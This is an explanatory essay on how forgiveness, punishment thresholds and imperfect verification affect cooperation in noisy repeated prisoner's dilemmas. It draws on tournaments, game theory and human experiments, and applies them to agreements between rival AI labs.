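*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulations, in which successful strategies become more common over time. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. The noise consisted of random errors in carrying out a choice, which contrition can repair, so the finding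 about contrite tit-for-tat does not apply to rivals who misread each other.

A recent replication suggests a less generous approach. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code for all 63 entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Without noise, tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs. When they flipped 1 percent of moves at random, tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten and average cooperation dropped from 75 to 65 percent. The new winner cooperated in 61 percent of its moves, compared with 70 percent for tit-for-tat. Strategies that cooperated less than their partners tended to do better.

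This seems to contradict the earlier tournament, but the competing programs were different. Contestants wrote the 1980 programs for a game without errors, and Knight and colleagues caution that many would have added error correction if they had expected noise. Some of those programs were probably easy for a less cooperative opponent to exploit. A lab with one or two main rivals would learn more from studying how those rivals respond to a breach than from any strategy's average rank.

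### Inferring whether a defection was accidental

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random and ignores the rival's record. Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy, uses that record to judge whether a defection was an accident. It estimates how likely the rival is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, initially assuming that the rival plays tit-for-tat. When the rival has responded to an outcome the same way several times in a row, the program treats that response as a firm rule.

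Suppose the rival has always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, but this time it defects. The program starts counting violations of this rule but keeps acting as if the rule still held. If the rival follows the rule the next time the same situation arises, the count resets to zero and the program treats the defection as noise. If the count passes a threshold (four in the best-performing version), the program treats the rival's behaviour as changed and starts to learn new rules. It chooses each move to maximise its expected score over roughly the next 60 rounds.

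Au and Nau entered the program in a 2005 competition with 165 entries. Each game lasted 200 rounds, and noise reversed 10 percent of moves. Neither player knew whether noise had reversed a given move, but both received payoffs for the altered move. The program's best version came third, with an average of 408 points per game. The two programs above it each had 19 helper programs, entered by the same contestants to feed them points. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd, both with about 388 points.

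Against the 105 entries outside such teams, the program reached mutual cooperation in 54 percent of rounds, compared with 33 percent for tit-for-tat and 55 percent for tit-for-two-tats. It received the sucker's payoff in 15 percent of rounds, compared with 20 percent for each of the other two. Using the record therefore gave it nearly as much cooperation as a lenient rule, with fewer losses to defectors.

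The method works best when rivals behave consistently and the game is long enough to reveal their habits. Labs would have far fewer than 200 rounds, and a company's policy can change with its leadership. The competition also had no misperceptions, so both programs had the same record of what had happened, while two labs with private evidence might have different records.

### Rivals who defect just often enough

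The main objection to forgiveness is that a rival can learn how much a lab will excuse and cheat by that amount, blaming each defection on error. The generosity bound partly answers this objection: if the lab forgives less often than the bound allows, the rival loses more on average by defecting than it gains, even though some defections go unpunished. But calculating the bound requires a reasonable estimate of the rival's payoffs and patience. The bound also assumes that each breach is small compared with the future of the relationship, so it offers no protection against one secret training run that could settle the contest.

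A lab can also count the defections it excuses and stop forgiving when there are more than errors would explain. Suppose it mistakes 5 percent of cooperative moves for defections and 5 percent of defections for cooperation. Over 100 rounds, it would see about 5 apparent defections from an honest rival and about 14 from a rival that cheats in a tenth of rounds. If it stops forgiving at the eleventh apparent defection, it will wrongly condemn the honest rival about 1 percent of the time and catch the cheating rival 84 percent of the time.

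Over 20 rounds, the count is much less useful. A limit of four observed defections keeps the risk of wrongly condemning an honest rival below 2 percent but catches the cheat only 30 percent of the time. With monthly reviews, 20 rounds take almost two years and 100 take more than eight. Better evidence in each round would therefore help labs more than counting over more rounds.

A rival can exploit an allowance much larger than the error rate. Champion, the program that came second in Axelrod's second tournament, retaliated after its first 25 moves only if the rival's overall cooperation rate had fallen below 60 percent, and even then not every time. A rival that defected in one round out of three from that point would never have triggered retaliation. It would have averaged 3.67 points per round while Champion averaged 2.

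Another entry, by Otto Borufsen, used its count more cautiously. It mostly played tit-for-tat but could break out of alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Every 25 moves it checked the rival's record and began to defect if the rival seemed to be playing randomly or defecting most of the time. Borufsen's program came tenth in the noisy rerun by Knight and colleagues, ahead of tit-for-tat.

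Rivals can also exploit the way a count resets. A rival that knew the threshold in Au and Nau's program could break a rule several times and then follow it once to clear its record. A lab could prevent this by gradually giving old violations less weight and by keeping its exact limit secret. But a rival that doesn't know the limit may not realise that it is close to losing the lab's forgiveness.

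### Strategies that cannot be outscored

In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) looked for strategies that avoid the trade-off. They call a strategy a "friendly rival" if it sustains full cooperation with a copy of itself when slips are very rare, and if no opponent can earn a higher long-run average than it does. Strict tit-for-tat meets only the second condition, and generous tit-for-tat meets only the first.

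No fixed rule that depends only on the previous round is a friendly rival, and only eight of the 65,536 rules that depend on the previous two rounds are. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rules are possible with a memory of three rounds, and a supercomputer search found roughly seven trillion friendly rivals among them.

One of these, CAPRI, is simple enough to describe. It cooperates as long as both players have cooperated. After defecting by mistake, it accepts punishment and keeps cooperating. If the other player defects from mutual cooperation, it punishes that player once and then cooperates again. During mutual defection, it returns to cooperation if either side cooperates. In all other cases it defects.

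If A plays CAPRI and B defects by mistake, A defects in the next round while B cooperates, and then both cooperate. B gets 5 and then 0, when it could have had 6 by cooperating in both rounds. A deliberate defection would earn B the same, so CAPRI can forgive every isolated defection after one punishment, whether the defection was accidental or deliberate. In Murase and Baek's evolutionary simulations, CAPRI outperformed other strategies across a wide range of conditions.

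These results assume no discounting, and all the errors are slips that both players can see. Suppose instead that A misreads one of B's cooperative moves as a defection. A punishes B, B punishes A for what looks like an unprovoked defection, and A treats B's punishment as a new offence. Four rounds after the misreading, both are defecting, and CAPRI's rules keep them defecting. Both return to cooperation if one of them then cooperates by accident, but if one only misreads a defection as cooperation, they soon go back to mutual defection.

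The problem is harder with more than two rivals. Murase and Baek report that a friendly rival in a group of *n* players must remember at least *n* rounds. *Five rules* left groups larger than three unsolved, and *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) addresses the general case. But longer memory doesn't help if the players remember different events. Two labs that often misread each other would do better with generous tit-for-tat, with its forgiveness kept below the bound, than with CAPRI.

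## When to punish on uncertain evidence, and for how long

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a fixed share of observed defections, whether the evidence is a leaked training log or a rumour about a chip order. A lab that knows how reliable its evidence is could instead punish only when that evidence is strong, but it would first have to estimate how likely it is that the rival cheated.

### From an alarm to a probability

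Suppose a lab checks every month whether its rival is training above the agreed limit. Each check raises an alarm 40 percent of the time if the rival is cheating and 2 percent of the time if it is complying. Before the first check, the lab thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the rival is cheating.

Among 10,000 rivals like this one, 100 would cheat and 9,900 would comply. In the first month, 40 of the cheaters and 198 of the compliant rivals would set off an alarm. Only 40 of those 238 alarms would be real, so one alarm means about a 17 percent chance that the rival is cheating.

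Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of cheating after the sign = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a sign is if the rival cheated than if it complied. For this alarm it is 0.40/0.02, or 20. The odds that the rival cheated start at 1 to 99. One alarm raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent, and a second, independent alarm raises them to 400 to 99, or about 80 percent. A month without an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61, so it cuts the odds by more than a third.

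How sure a lab should be that its rival defected depends heavily on what the lab believed before the alarm. A lab that started at 10 percent would be at 69 percent after one alarm. O'Neill (1991) points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that two groups can examine the same treaty evidence, both reason correctly and still disagree about whether the other side cheated.

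Whether 17 percent is enough to act on depends on how harmful each mistake would be. O'Neill applies the usual rule of decision analysis, under which a government accuses the other side if accusing has the higher expected value. At odds of 20 to 99, retaliation is worthwhile only if overlooking a violation would be about five times as harmful as punishing an innocent rival. After two independent alarms, overlooking a violation need only be a quarter as harmful.

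### Alarms that repeat

Even if false alarms are rare, a lab that retaliates at the first alarm will probably punish a compliant rival within three years. Such a rival has a 48 percent chance (0.98³⁶) of getting through 36 monthly checks without an alarm, and so a 52 percent chance of setting off at least one. Waiting for a second alarm reduces the risk to 16 percent. The delay is fairly short if the rival is cheating every month, since it would then set off its second alarm after five months on average.

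The number of alarms means little without the number of quiet checks. Two alarms in two months make cheating 80 percent likely, but two in ten months make it only 7 percent likely, because a rival that cheated all along would probably have set off more. If the rival may have started cheating only recently, though, the earlier quiet months are no evidence in its favour.

The 80 percent figure also assumes that one false alarm does not make another more likely. Two news reports that rest on the same chip supplier's tip violate this assumption. If the tip is wrong, both reports are wrong, so the second has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 17 percent.

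Repeated checks on one purchase are an intermediate case. Suppose a purchase that has raised one alarm has a 70 percent chance of raising another the next month if the rival is cheating, and a 50 percent chance if it is complying. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 and raises the probability of cheating from 17 to 22 percent. A reading of electricity use at the data centre might add more if its errors have different causes from those of the purchase checks.

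### Where to set the threshold

Evidence usually comes in degrees, so a lab must decide how much of it counts as an alarm. Suppose each check gives a suspicion score that follows a bell curve, and that cheating raises the average score by 1.8 standard deviations. The table shows three thresholds, from the strictest standard of evidence to the loosest.

| False alarms per check | Detection per check | Chance of cheating after one alarm | Compliant rival sets off an alarm within 36 months | Cheating rival sets off an alarm within 3 months |
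|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 31% | 17% | 52% |
| 2% | 40% | 17% | 52% | 78% |
| 10% | 70% | 7% | 98% | 97% |

Demanding more evidence before punishing protects innocent rivals but lets more violations through. O'Neill plots this tradeoff between a detection system's detection and false alarm rates as an "identification curve". Users of the system can choose any point on the curve, but only better evidence can improve both rates at once. O'Neill objects to rating a system by its detection rate alone, because a system that always raised an alarm would score perfectly. American intelligence agencies rated systems this way in the late 1970s, when "high confidence" meant a 90 to 100 percent chance of detecting a violation.

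*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, needed because the inspected party can adjust its behaviour to the test. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991), Blue estimates the size of Red's nuclear tests from seismic readings and challenges any that appear to exceed a threshold. Red would most like to violate the treaty unchallenged.

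Blue does best with the most lenient threshold that still makes Red prefer to comply, since a stricter one only adds false challenges. But when Blue is unsure of Red's preferences, it should lean towards strictness, because a slightly too strict threshold does little harm, while a slightly too lenient one fails to deter Red at all.

Red might also be a state that no threshold would deter, or one that would comply anyway. Weissenberger finds that if Red is likely enough to be deterrable, Blue should set the threshold to deter it. Otherwise, Blue should follow its beliefs about Red, and in some cases it should not verify at all.

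### Better monitoring, less conclusive alarms

Because rivals respond to monitoring, a better system can leave an inspector less sure whether an alarm indicates a real violation. In one of O'Neill's examples, a weak indicator flags 30 percent of violations and 20 percent of innocent conduct, while an improved one flags 76 percent of violations and 10 percent of innocent conduct. O'Neill then calculates how often the inspected state would violate under each system, assuming the state knows how accurate the system is.

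| | Weak indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Violation before any evidence | 53% | 12% |
| Violation after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Violation after no alarm | 50% | 3% |

With the improved indicator, an alarm leaves the inspector completely undecided. The likelihood ratio of an alarm has risen from 1.5 to 7.6, but the prior odds of a violation have fallen by an even larger factor, because few states would risk cheating under such good surveillance. The inspector is still better off, since violations are much rarer. In the 1980s, some American officials favoured accepting only agreements that yield unambiguous evidence, a policy that could lead a government to reject the better system.

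In another of O'Neill's examples, a better system slightly increases cheating. It cuts false alarms from 20 to 10 percent but raises detection only from 44 to 46 percent. The inspector becomes more cautious about accusing, and the chance of a violation rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. Both sides still prefer the new system because it leads to far fewer false accusations.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, analyses agreements that no third party enforces and derives several paradoxes, including that the better the verification technology, the less often states will use it. As a simple illustration, suppose a state gains 2 points if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if inspectors catch it. Cheating has no expected gain once the chance of being caught reaches one quarter. If each inspection catches 40 percent of violations, the inspector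 must inspect in 62.5 percent of rounds. If each catches 80 percent, 31 percent of rounds are enough, so fewer inspections can reflect better technology rather than neglect.

Wittman's model leaves out degrees of suspicion. O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990) groups it with models that reduce all evidence to a single indicator that is either "innocent" or "guilty". AI adds another complication because, according to War on the Rocks, better analytics would reveal more violations but also more of the inspected party's secrets.

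### Punishing when nobody cheated

Weissenberger notes that once Red is complying, Blue would rather stop issuing challenges. But if Red expected Blue to stop, it would cheat. To deter Red, Blue therefore has to commit in advance to acting on alarms that it will have good reason to think are false.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyse the same problem in cartels. The firms in their model agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm overproduced or just that demand was weak.

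The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each keeps to its limit. When the price falls below it, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing as much as they would without a cartel, whatever happens to the price in the meantime. Then they go back to their limits. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes such a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the added risk costs each firm at least as much as it would gain by overproducing.

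In equilibrium no firm overproduces, and every firm can work this out, so when the price drops they all know that weak demand was the cause. The probability of guilt after an alarm is zero rather than 17 percent, but they start the price war anyway. If they let low prices pass, overproduction would carry no penalty and firms would stop keeping to their production limits. Each firm also has an immediate reason to take part in the price war, because it can't gain by producing less on its own while the war lasts.

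Green and Porter illustrate the model with an industry that reviews prices weekly. In normal times, the price has a 2.5 percent chance each week of falling below the trigger, which starts a ten-week price war. The industry therefore has about 40 weeks of restraint between price wars. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model, recurring price wars sustain the cartel, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that it was failing. A temporary return to racing between AI labs would likewise not prove that their agreement had failed.

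The model requires everyone to see the same signal and know in advance what will follow from it. Green and Porter think an arrangement this complex would probably need an explicit agreement.

### The shortest punishment that deters

The same reasoning gives a punishment length for two labs. Assume that alarms are public and occur in 2 percent of rounds when both labs cooperate and 40 percent when one defects. After an alarm, both labs defect for *k* rounds, ignoring any alarms meanwhile, and then resume cooperation. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the discount factor *w* is 0.95.

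Let *V* be the discounted value of all future payoffs at the start of a cooperative round, and *U* the value at the start of a punishment. Then

*V* = 3 + *w*(0.98*V* + 0.02*U*)

*U* = (1 − *w*ᵏ)/(1 − *w*) + *w*ᵏ*V*.

The first term of *U* is the value of *k* rounds at 1 point each. A lab that defects once gains 2 points and raises the chance of an alarm from 2 to 40 percent. Defecting does not pay if

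2 ≤ *w*(0.40 − 0.02)(*V* − *U*) = 0.361(*V* − *U*).

| Length of punishment | Cost of a punishment, *V* − *U* | Expected loss from one defection | Average payoff if both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.96 | 0.71 | 2.96 |
| 2 rounds | 3.76 | 1.36 | 2.93 |
| 3 rounds | 5.41 | 1.95 | 2.90 |
| 4 rounds | 6.93 | 2.50 | 2.87 |
| 10 rounds | 13.93 | 5.03 | 2.74 |
| Permanent | 28.99 | 10.46 | 2.45 |

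Three rounds fall just short of the required 2 points, so four is the shortest punishment that deters. As a check, setting *k* = 4 gives *U* = 3.71 + 0.8145*V*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *V* = 57.37 and *U* = 50.43. The average payoff per round is *V*(1 − *w*), or 2.87.

Permanent punishment imposes about five times the loss needed to deter defection. It lowers the average payoff to 2.45 because the first false alarm, which comes after 50 rounds on average, ends cooperation for good. With four-round punishments, each lab loses about 7 points per false alarm, and cooperation then resumes.

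Some pairs of labs are too impatient for any punishment to work. With detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, even permanent punishment deters only if

*w* ≥ 1/(1 + *d* − 2*f*),

which is 0.74 here. Perfect monitoring, with *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, brings the requirement down to 1/2, the figure for grim trigger in a game without noise.

Labs can also choose the threshold and the length of punishment together. If the public alarm had the error rates in the earlier table, the shortest punishment that deters defection would last six rounds at a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, four at 2 percent and three at 10 percent. The average payoffs would be 2.95, 2.87 and 2.57 respectively. Rarer, longer punishments do better because they rest on stronger evidence, which is less often mistaken. But if the threshold were strict enough to cut the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent, labs would detect fewer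 than 3 percent of defections, and even permanent punishment would not deter them.

Four rounds of punishment leave little room for error about the rival's motives. If the temptation payoff were 5.5 instead of 5, four rounds would barely be enough. The labs could reduce the temptation by agreeing on a looser training limit. Green and Porter report a similar result for cartels, whose members do best by giving up some profit in normal times so that they need fewer or shorter price wars.

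After a false alarm, both labs would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment. But if they expect to talk each other out of it every time, the threat no longer deters defection. Communication can therefore weaken an agreement that relies on punishment, unless it brings new evidence about what happened.

### When each side has its own alarm

When alarms are public, both labs know when a punishment begins and ends, but when alarms are private, neither lab knows what the other has seen.

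Lab A gets an alarm in round 10. If both labs have complied, there is only a 2 percent chance that B also got one in that round, so if A starts a four-round punishment in round 11, B will almost certainly still be cooperating. B's alarm may then go off, but B cannot tell whether A is punishing or cheating, or how many rounds of punishment remain. B may start its own punishment just as A returns to cooperation.

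A also has little reason to punish. If it believes that B is following the agreement, it must conclude that the alarm is false, and defecting would risk setting off B's alarm, the same threat that keeps A from cheating. But if A ignores its private alarms, B can cheat without consequences. A public alarm does give A a reason to punish, because A knows that B is about to defect as well.

One option is for each lab to respond in a way that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither has to guess what the other saw. Generous tit-for-tat with its forgiveness rate at the upper bound is a rough example.

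### What the folk theorems establish

Folk theorems describe which outcomes patient players could sustain in a repeated game. In the basic version, where everyone sees every move, players who value the future enough can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma that lowest payoff is 1 point, so steady cooperation at 3 points each is possible, but so are many worse outcomes. The theorems show that a suitable equilibrium exists but don't show that real players would find it.

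*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the result to noisy public signals. Its central condition is that the signals can statistically distinguish one player's deviation from another's, which allows punishment to fall on the suspect alone. If an alarm points to lab B, A can defect for a few rounds while B continues to cooperate, and together they earn 5 points per round. If the alarm points to neither lab, both must defect, and together they earn only 2. Green and Porter's cartel faces the second case because a low price doesn't identify an offender.

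"Patient enough" can still mean very patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, show how much patience is necessary for a given quality of monitoring. In any equilibrium, a player's average gain from a deviation satisfies

gain ≤ √[*w*/(1 − *w*) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes signal probabilities. For a single alarm it is (*d* − *f*)²/[*f*(1 − *f*)], or 7.4 with the rates used here. If the alarm caught only 3 percent of defections, detectability would be about 0.005. The formula includes payoff variance because signals deter defection only if payoffs change in response to them.

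The bound holds for private as well as public signals, and it implies that cooperation is impossible if detectability is too low relative to impatience. Checking more often may not help, because if labs replaced a monthly check with daily checks that were each a thirtieth as informative, the ratio of detectability to impatience would stay about the same.

Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves that the folk theorem holds with private signals for almost all two-player games if each player can receive enough different signals, even without communication or a shared random device. The difficulty with private alarms can therefore be overcome in principle, but the proof assumes extremely patient players, so it is weak evidence about two labs that expect twenty reviews.

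Other results assume that players can communicate. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Public Communication*, assumes "cheap talk", meaning messages that are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. Players can then sustain payoffs above those of the one-round equilibrium, provided that the signals distinguish between each player's possible actions. *Sufficient communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring* broadens a theorem by Kandori and Matsushima by letting players publicly disclose all the private information on which they might base their future moves. Two labs that disclosed their alarms would be closer to the case of public monitoring, but each would need a reason to report honestly.

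Most of this theory also assumes that players know how often each signal occurs under compliance and under cheating. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, relax that assumption for public signals and still obtain a folk theorem, provided the signals meet conditions that let players identify what they need to know. Labs would begin with no record of confirmed breaches from which to estimate a 40 percent detection rate, and even a false alarm rate of 2 percent a month would take years to measure.

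## Experiments with people who play noisy games

Experimenters have paid volunteers at universities to play repeated games in which some moves go wrong, to test whether people cooperate despite the noise.

### Waiting for a second defection

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 people at Harvard. Each person played around ten games, always with a new partner. After every round a game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In most sessions a computer reversed one move in eight at random. Both players saw the resulting move, but only the player whose move had been reversed was told about it. A player who saw a defection therefore couldn't tell whether the partner had intended it.

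| Benefit to the partner | Moves reversed | Cooperative moves | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 in 8 | 32% | 29% |
| 4 points | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% |
| 5 points | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% |
| 8 points | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 points | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% |
| 8 points | None | 78% | 42% |

When cooperating gave the partner 3 points, the threat of retaliation was slightly too weak to deter defection. Defecting saved a player 2 points, but against a tit-for-tat partner it lost them an average of 3 × 7/8 × 3/4, or 1.97 points, in the next round. The 7/8 is the chance that there is a next round. Because errors reversed one intended move in eight, retaliation lowered the partner's chance of cooperating from 7/8 to 1/8, a drop of 3/4. No other strategy could sustain cooperation in this game. Always defecting was the most common strategy and earned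 the most.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that about six in ten participants used lenient strategies in the other games, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 18 percent in the 3-point game. They found the mix of strategies that best fitted how people played in their last four games. Such estimates depend on which strategies are considered, as Bigoni and colleagues showed for tit-for-tat when they reanalysed the data. But the raw moves also show leniency. With a benefit of 8 points, players kept cooperating after 42 percent of first defections when errors were impossible, and after 77 percent when one move in sixteen went wrong. Many participants wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

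Players seem to have counted defections rather than forgiven at random. Strategies that retaliate only after a second or third defection fit most of their leniency better than generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random. Nobody appears to have played win-stay, lose-shift.

Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated how each strategy would do against the estimated mix of players. With a benefit of 8 points, tit-for-two-tats earned the most of the strategies people used, 29.7 points per game. Strict tit-for-tat earned 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. In games this short, retaliating at once lost few points, and the large losses came from never forgiving or never cooperating. Yet 23 percent of participants in this game always defected, and someone who never tries cooperation has little chance of finding out that it would earn more points.

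Lenient players could be exploited, but only slightly. In the 8-point game, a player who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2 percent more than the best strategy in use. In the 4-point game, the best strategy of this kind would have earned about 6 percent more. Nobody seems to have found these strategies in a 90-minute session, but a rival with analysts and a strong reason to look might.

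### A slightly generous partner

Restraint is often a matter of degree, such as how far to scale down a training run. In an experiment by Van Lange and colleagues, players decided in each round how many of their ten coins to give away. A coin was worth half a guilder to its holder and a whole guilder to the other player. There were 205 participants, and the analysis covers 184 of them. Each played 53 rounds against a programmed partner. A strict partner gave back as many coins as it had received in the previous round, and a generous one gave back one more. In the noisy conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds. It reduced the participant's gifts, the partner's, or both, depending on the condition.

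Without noise, participants gave the strict partner 7.6 coins per round and the generous partner 6.8, a difference that could be due to chance. With noise, gifts to the strict partner fell to between 4.6 and 5.5 coins, while gifts to the generous partner stayed between 6.3 and 6.8. The gap was already clear after two noisy rounds. Participants also formed a worse impression of the strict partner under noise, although it followed the same rule as before, and their impression of the generous partner hardly changed.

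Most of the benefit of generosity went to the participants, not to the generous partner. Averaged over the conditions with and without noise, the generous partner earned 7.97 guilders per round and the strict one earned 7.86. Participants earned 8.80 against the generous partner and 7.72 against the strict one. A lab that cares only about its own results would therefore have less reason to be generous than one might infer from the cooperation figures.

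The noise in this experiment could only make a player look less cooperative. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, noise could also make gifts larger than intended. Noise again reduced cooperation only with the strict partner, but the generous partner did not receive significantly more than the strict one.

### Seeing what the partner intended

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, changed one feature of the Harvard game by showing players both their partner's actual move and the move the partner had intended. One move in eight still went wrong, and points still depended on the actual moves. The study compared these sessions with games with hidden intentions and games without errors, using 338 participants in total.

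| Benefit to the partner | Cooperation, intentions hidden | Cooperation, intentions shown | Cooperation, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing players their partners' intended moves restored cooperation to roughly its level in a game without errors. In the 3-point game, it also made cooperation possible in equilibrium, because players could punish deliberate defections and ignore accidents. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, participants' next move matched the intended one 82 percent of the time.

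Participants also used simpler strategies. In the 8-point game they became less lenient, and kept cooperating after 55 percent of first defections instead of 66 percent. Much of the leniency in the earlier experiment probably came from not knowing whether the partner had meant to defect. A lab with good evidence that a breach was deliberate would have less reason to wait for another one before responding.

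A minority of participants took outcomes into account. In the 3-point game, about 15 percent used a strategy that counted accidental defections against the partner as well as deliberate ones. In the 8-point game, about 19 percent forgave attempted defections that turned into cooperation by chance. So even clear proof that a breach was an accident might not satisfy every rival, particularly when the gains from cooperation are small.

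No inspector could establish a rival's intentions with certainty, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what evidence about intentions can achieve. Even so, players defected in between a quarter and two fifths of their moves.

### Claims of good intent

Rivals can always claim that they meant well. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested such claims with 312 participants at the University of Nottingham. The error rate was again one in eight, and a player who cooperated gave the other player 1.5 or 2 times as many points as they gave up, as in the 3-point and 4-point games at Harvard. In half the sessions, players sent a message with every move to tell the other player which move they had chosen. They could lie, and the message had no direct effect on anyone's points.

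Cheap-talk messages increased cooperation only where players already had a reason to cooperate. With the higher benefit, they raised it from 33 to 44 percent of moves. With the lower benefit, cooperation fell from 25 to 21 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. In the Harvard experiment, showing true intentions had nearly doubled cooperation at that same lower benefit.

Most messages were true, 78 percent in the higher-benefit game and 68 percent in the lower-benefit game. Players who meant to cooperate almost always said so. In both games, players who meant to defect claimed to have cooperated about 40 percent of the time, and more than half the time when it was their first defection against that partner. Over 90 percent of participants lied at least once.

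A defection was more likely to be an accident if the player claimed good intentions, but still far from certain to be one. In the higher-benefit game, about one observed defection in ten was an accident. Players who had meant to cooperate were about 2.5 times as likely to claim good intentions as players who had not, so the claim multiplied the odds of an accident by about 2.5. Of the defections that came with such a claim, 24 percent were accidents in the higher-benefit game and only 8 percent in the lower-benefit game.

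Participants accepted excuses only to a limited extent, and less when the partner repeated them. In the higher-benefit game, 52 percent cooperated after a partner who had cooperated in the previous round defected and gave an excuse. Only 16 percent cooperated after a partner defected and gave an excuse twice in a row. When a partner who had previously cooperated admitted to defecting on purpose, 29 percent still cooperated.

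In the lower-benefit game, the one-fifth of participants who usually opened with a defection and a false claim earned 0.43 per round, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. In the higher-benefit game, people who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95 per round, compared with 0.85 for the others, although the few who always defected and lied earned about as much as the cooperators.

Talking at the start may not be enough to keep players cooperating. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that when players could talk before a noisy game, cooperation started high and then fell steadily in later rounds.

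### Public and private signals

In the experiments described so far, both players saw the same moves, even if they did not know the intentions behind them. Rivals who misread each other have no shared record of what happened. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared three versions of a prisoner's dilemma, in which players saw each other's moves accurately, received noisy public signals, or received noisy private signals. In the working paper (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015), each noisy signal had a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Each round also had a 10 percent chance of being the last, and expected payoffs were the same in all three versions.

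People cooperated at comparable rates whether they saw moves accurately or under either kind of noise. This is surprising because, in theory, cooperation under private signals requires very intricate strategies. Participants seem to have managed by waiting before they retaliated. The most common cooperative strategies were all lenient under both kinds of noise, but not when players saw moves accurately. A lab that receives a private and possibly false sign of a breach could also wait before retaliating, as long as the delay would not put it at too much risk.

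Private signals may still have made conflicts harder to end. In the working paper, people were less forgiving with private signals than with public ones and matched each other's moves slightly less often. The abstract of the published version reports only that strategies under noise were more lenient and more complex, so the difference in forgiveness is less certain.

Aoyagi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with private signals, by Matsushima and Toyama, in which participants reacted more strongly to more accurate signals. A simple class of theoretical equilibria predicts the reverse.

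### From students to boards and governments

Participants in the 2012 Harvard experiment earned $22 on average, including $10 for showing up. Thirty points were worth a dollar, so each act of cooperation cost about 7 cents. People took an average of 1.3 seconds to choose a move. In the coin experiment the money was hypothetical. These studies varied the ratio of benefit to cost but not the size of the stakes. Larger stakes make it worse to be cheated but also make lasting cooperation more valuable, so it is hard to predict how they would affect a board's decisions.

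Cooperation is probably harder when groups make the decisions. Van Lange and colleagues cite research by Insko and others which found that groups are much less cooperative and more competitive with each other than individuals are. Tit-for-tat was still among the better ways to get groups to cooperate, but Van Lange and colleagues warn that generosity is risky where competitive motives are strong. If labs and governments behave like those groups, fewer than six in ten may be lenient.

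Participants also had far more practice than labs would get. A typical Harvard session had about 90 rounds, which would take labs more than seven years with monthly reviews. The main results come from the last third of each session. In the 4-point game, people became more willing to start by cooperating as they met new partners, but a lab has only a few rivals and no practice games. The experimenters told participants the exact payoffs and error rate, which labs would have to guess.

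The random ending also matters, because cooperation tends to break down in experiments where players know which round is the last. A fixed-term agreement between labs could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to noise.

The greatest difference from competition between AI labs is that no participant could suffer an irreversible loss. In the 2012 experiment, everyone started with 50 points and lost 2 each time they were cheated, and nobody's balance ever fell below 19. A lab that wrongly trusts a rival might never catch up, in which case waiting for a second defection would be too risky. The 2026 AI race experiment is closer to the real problem in this respect, because a setback can wipe out a company's earnings.

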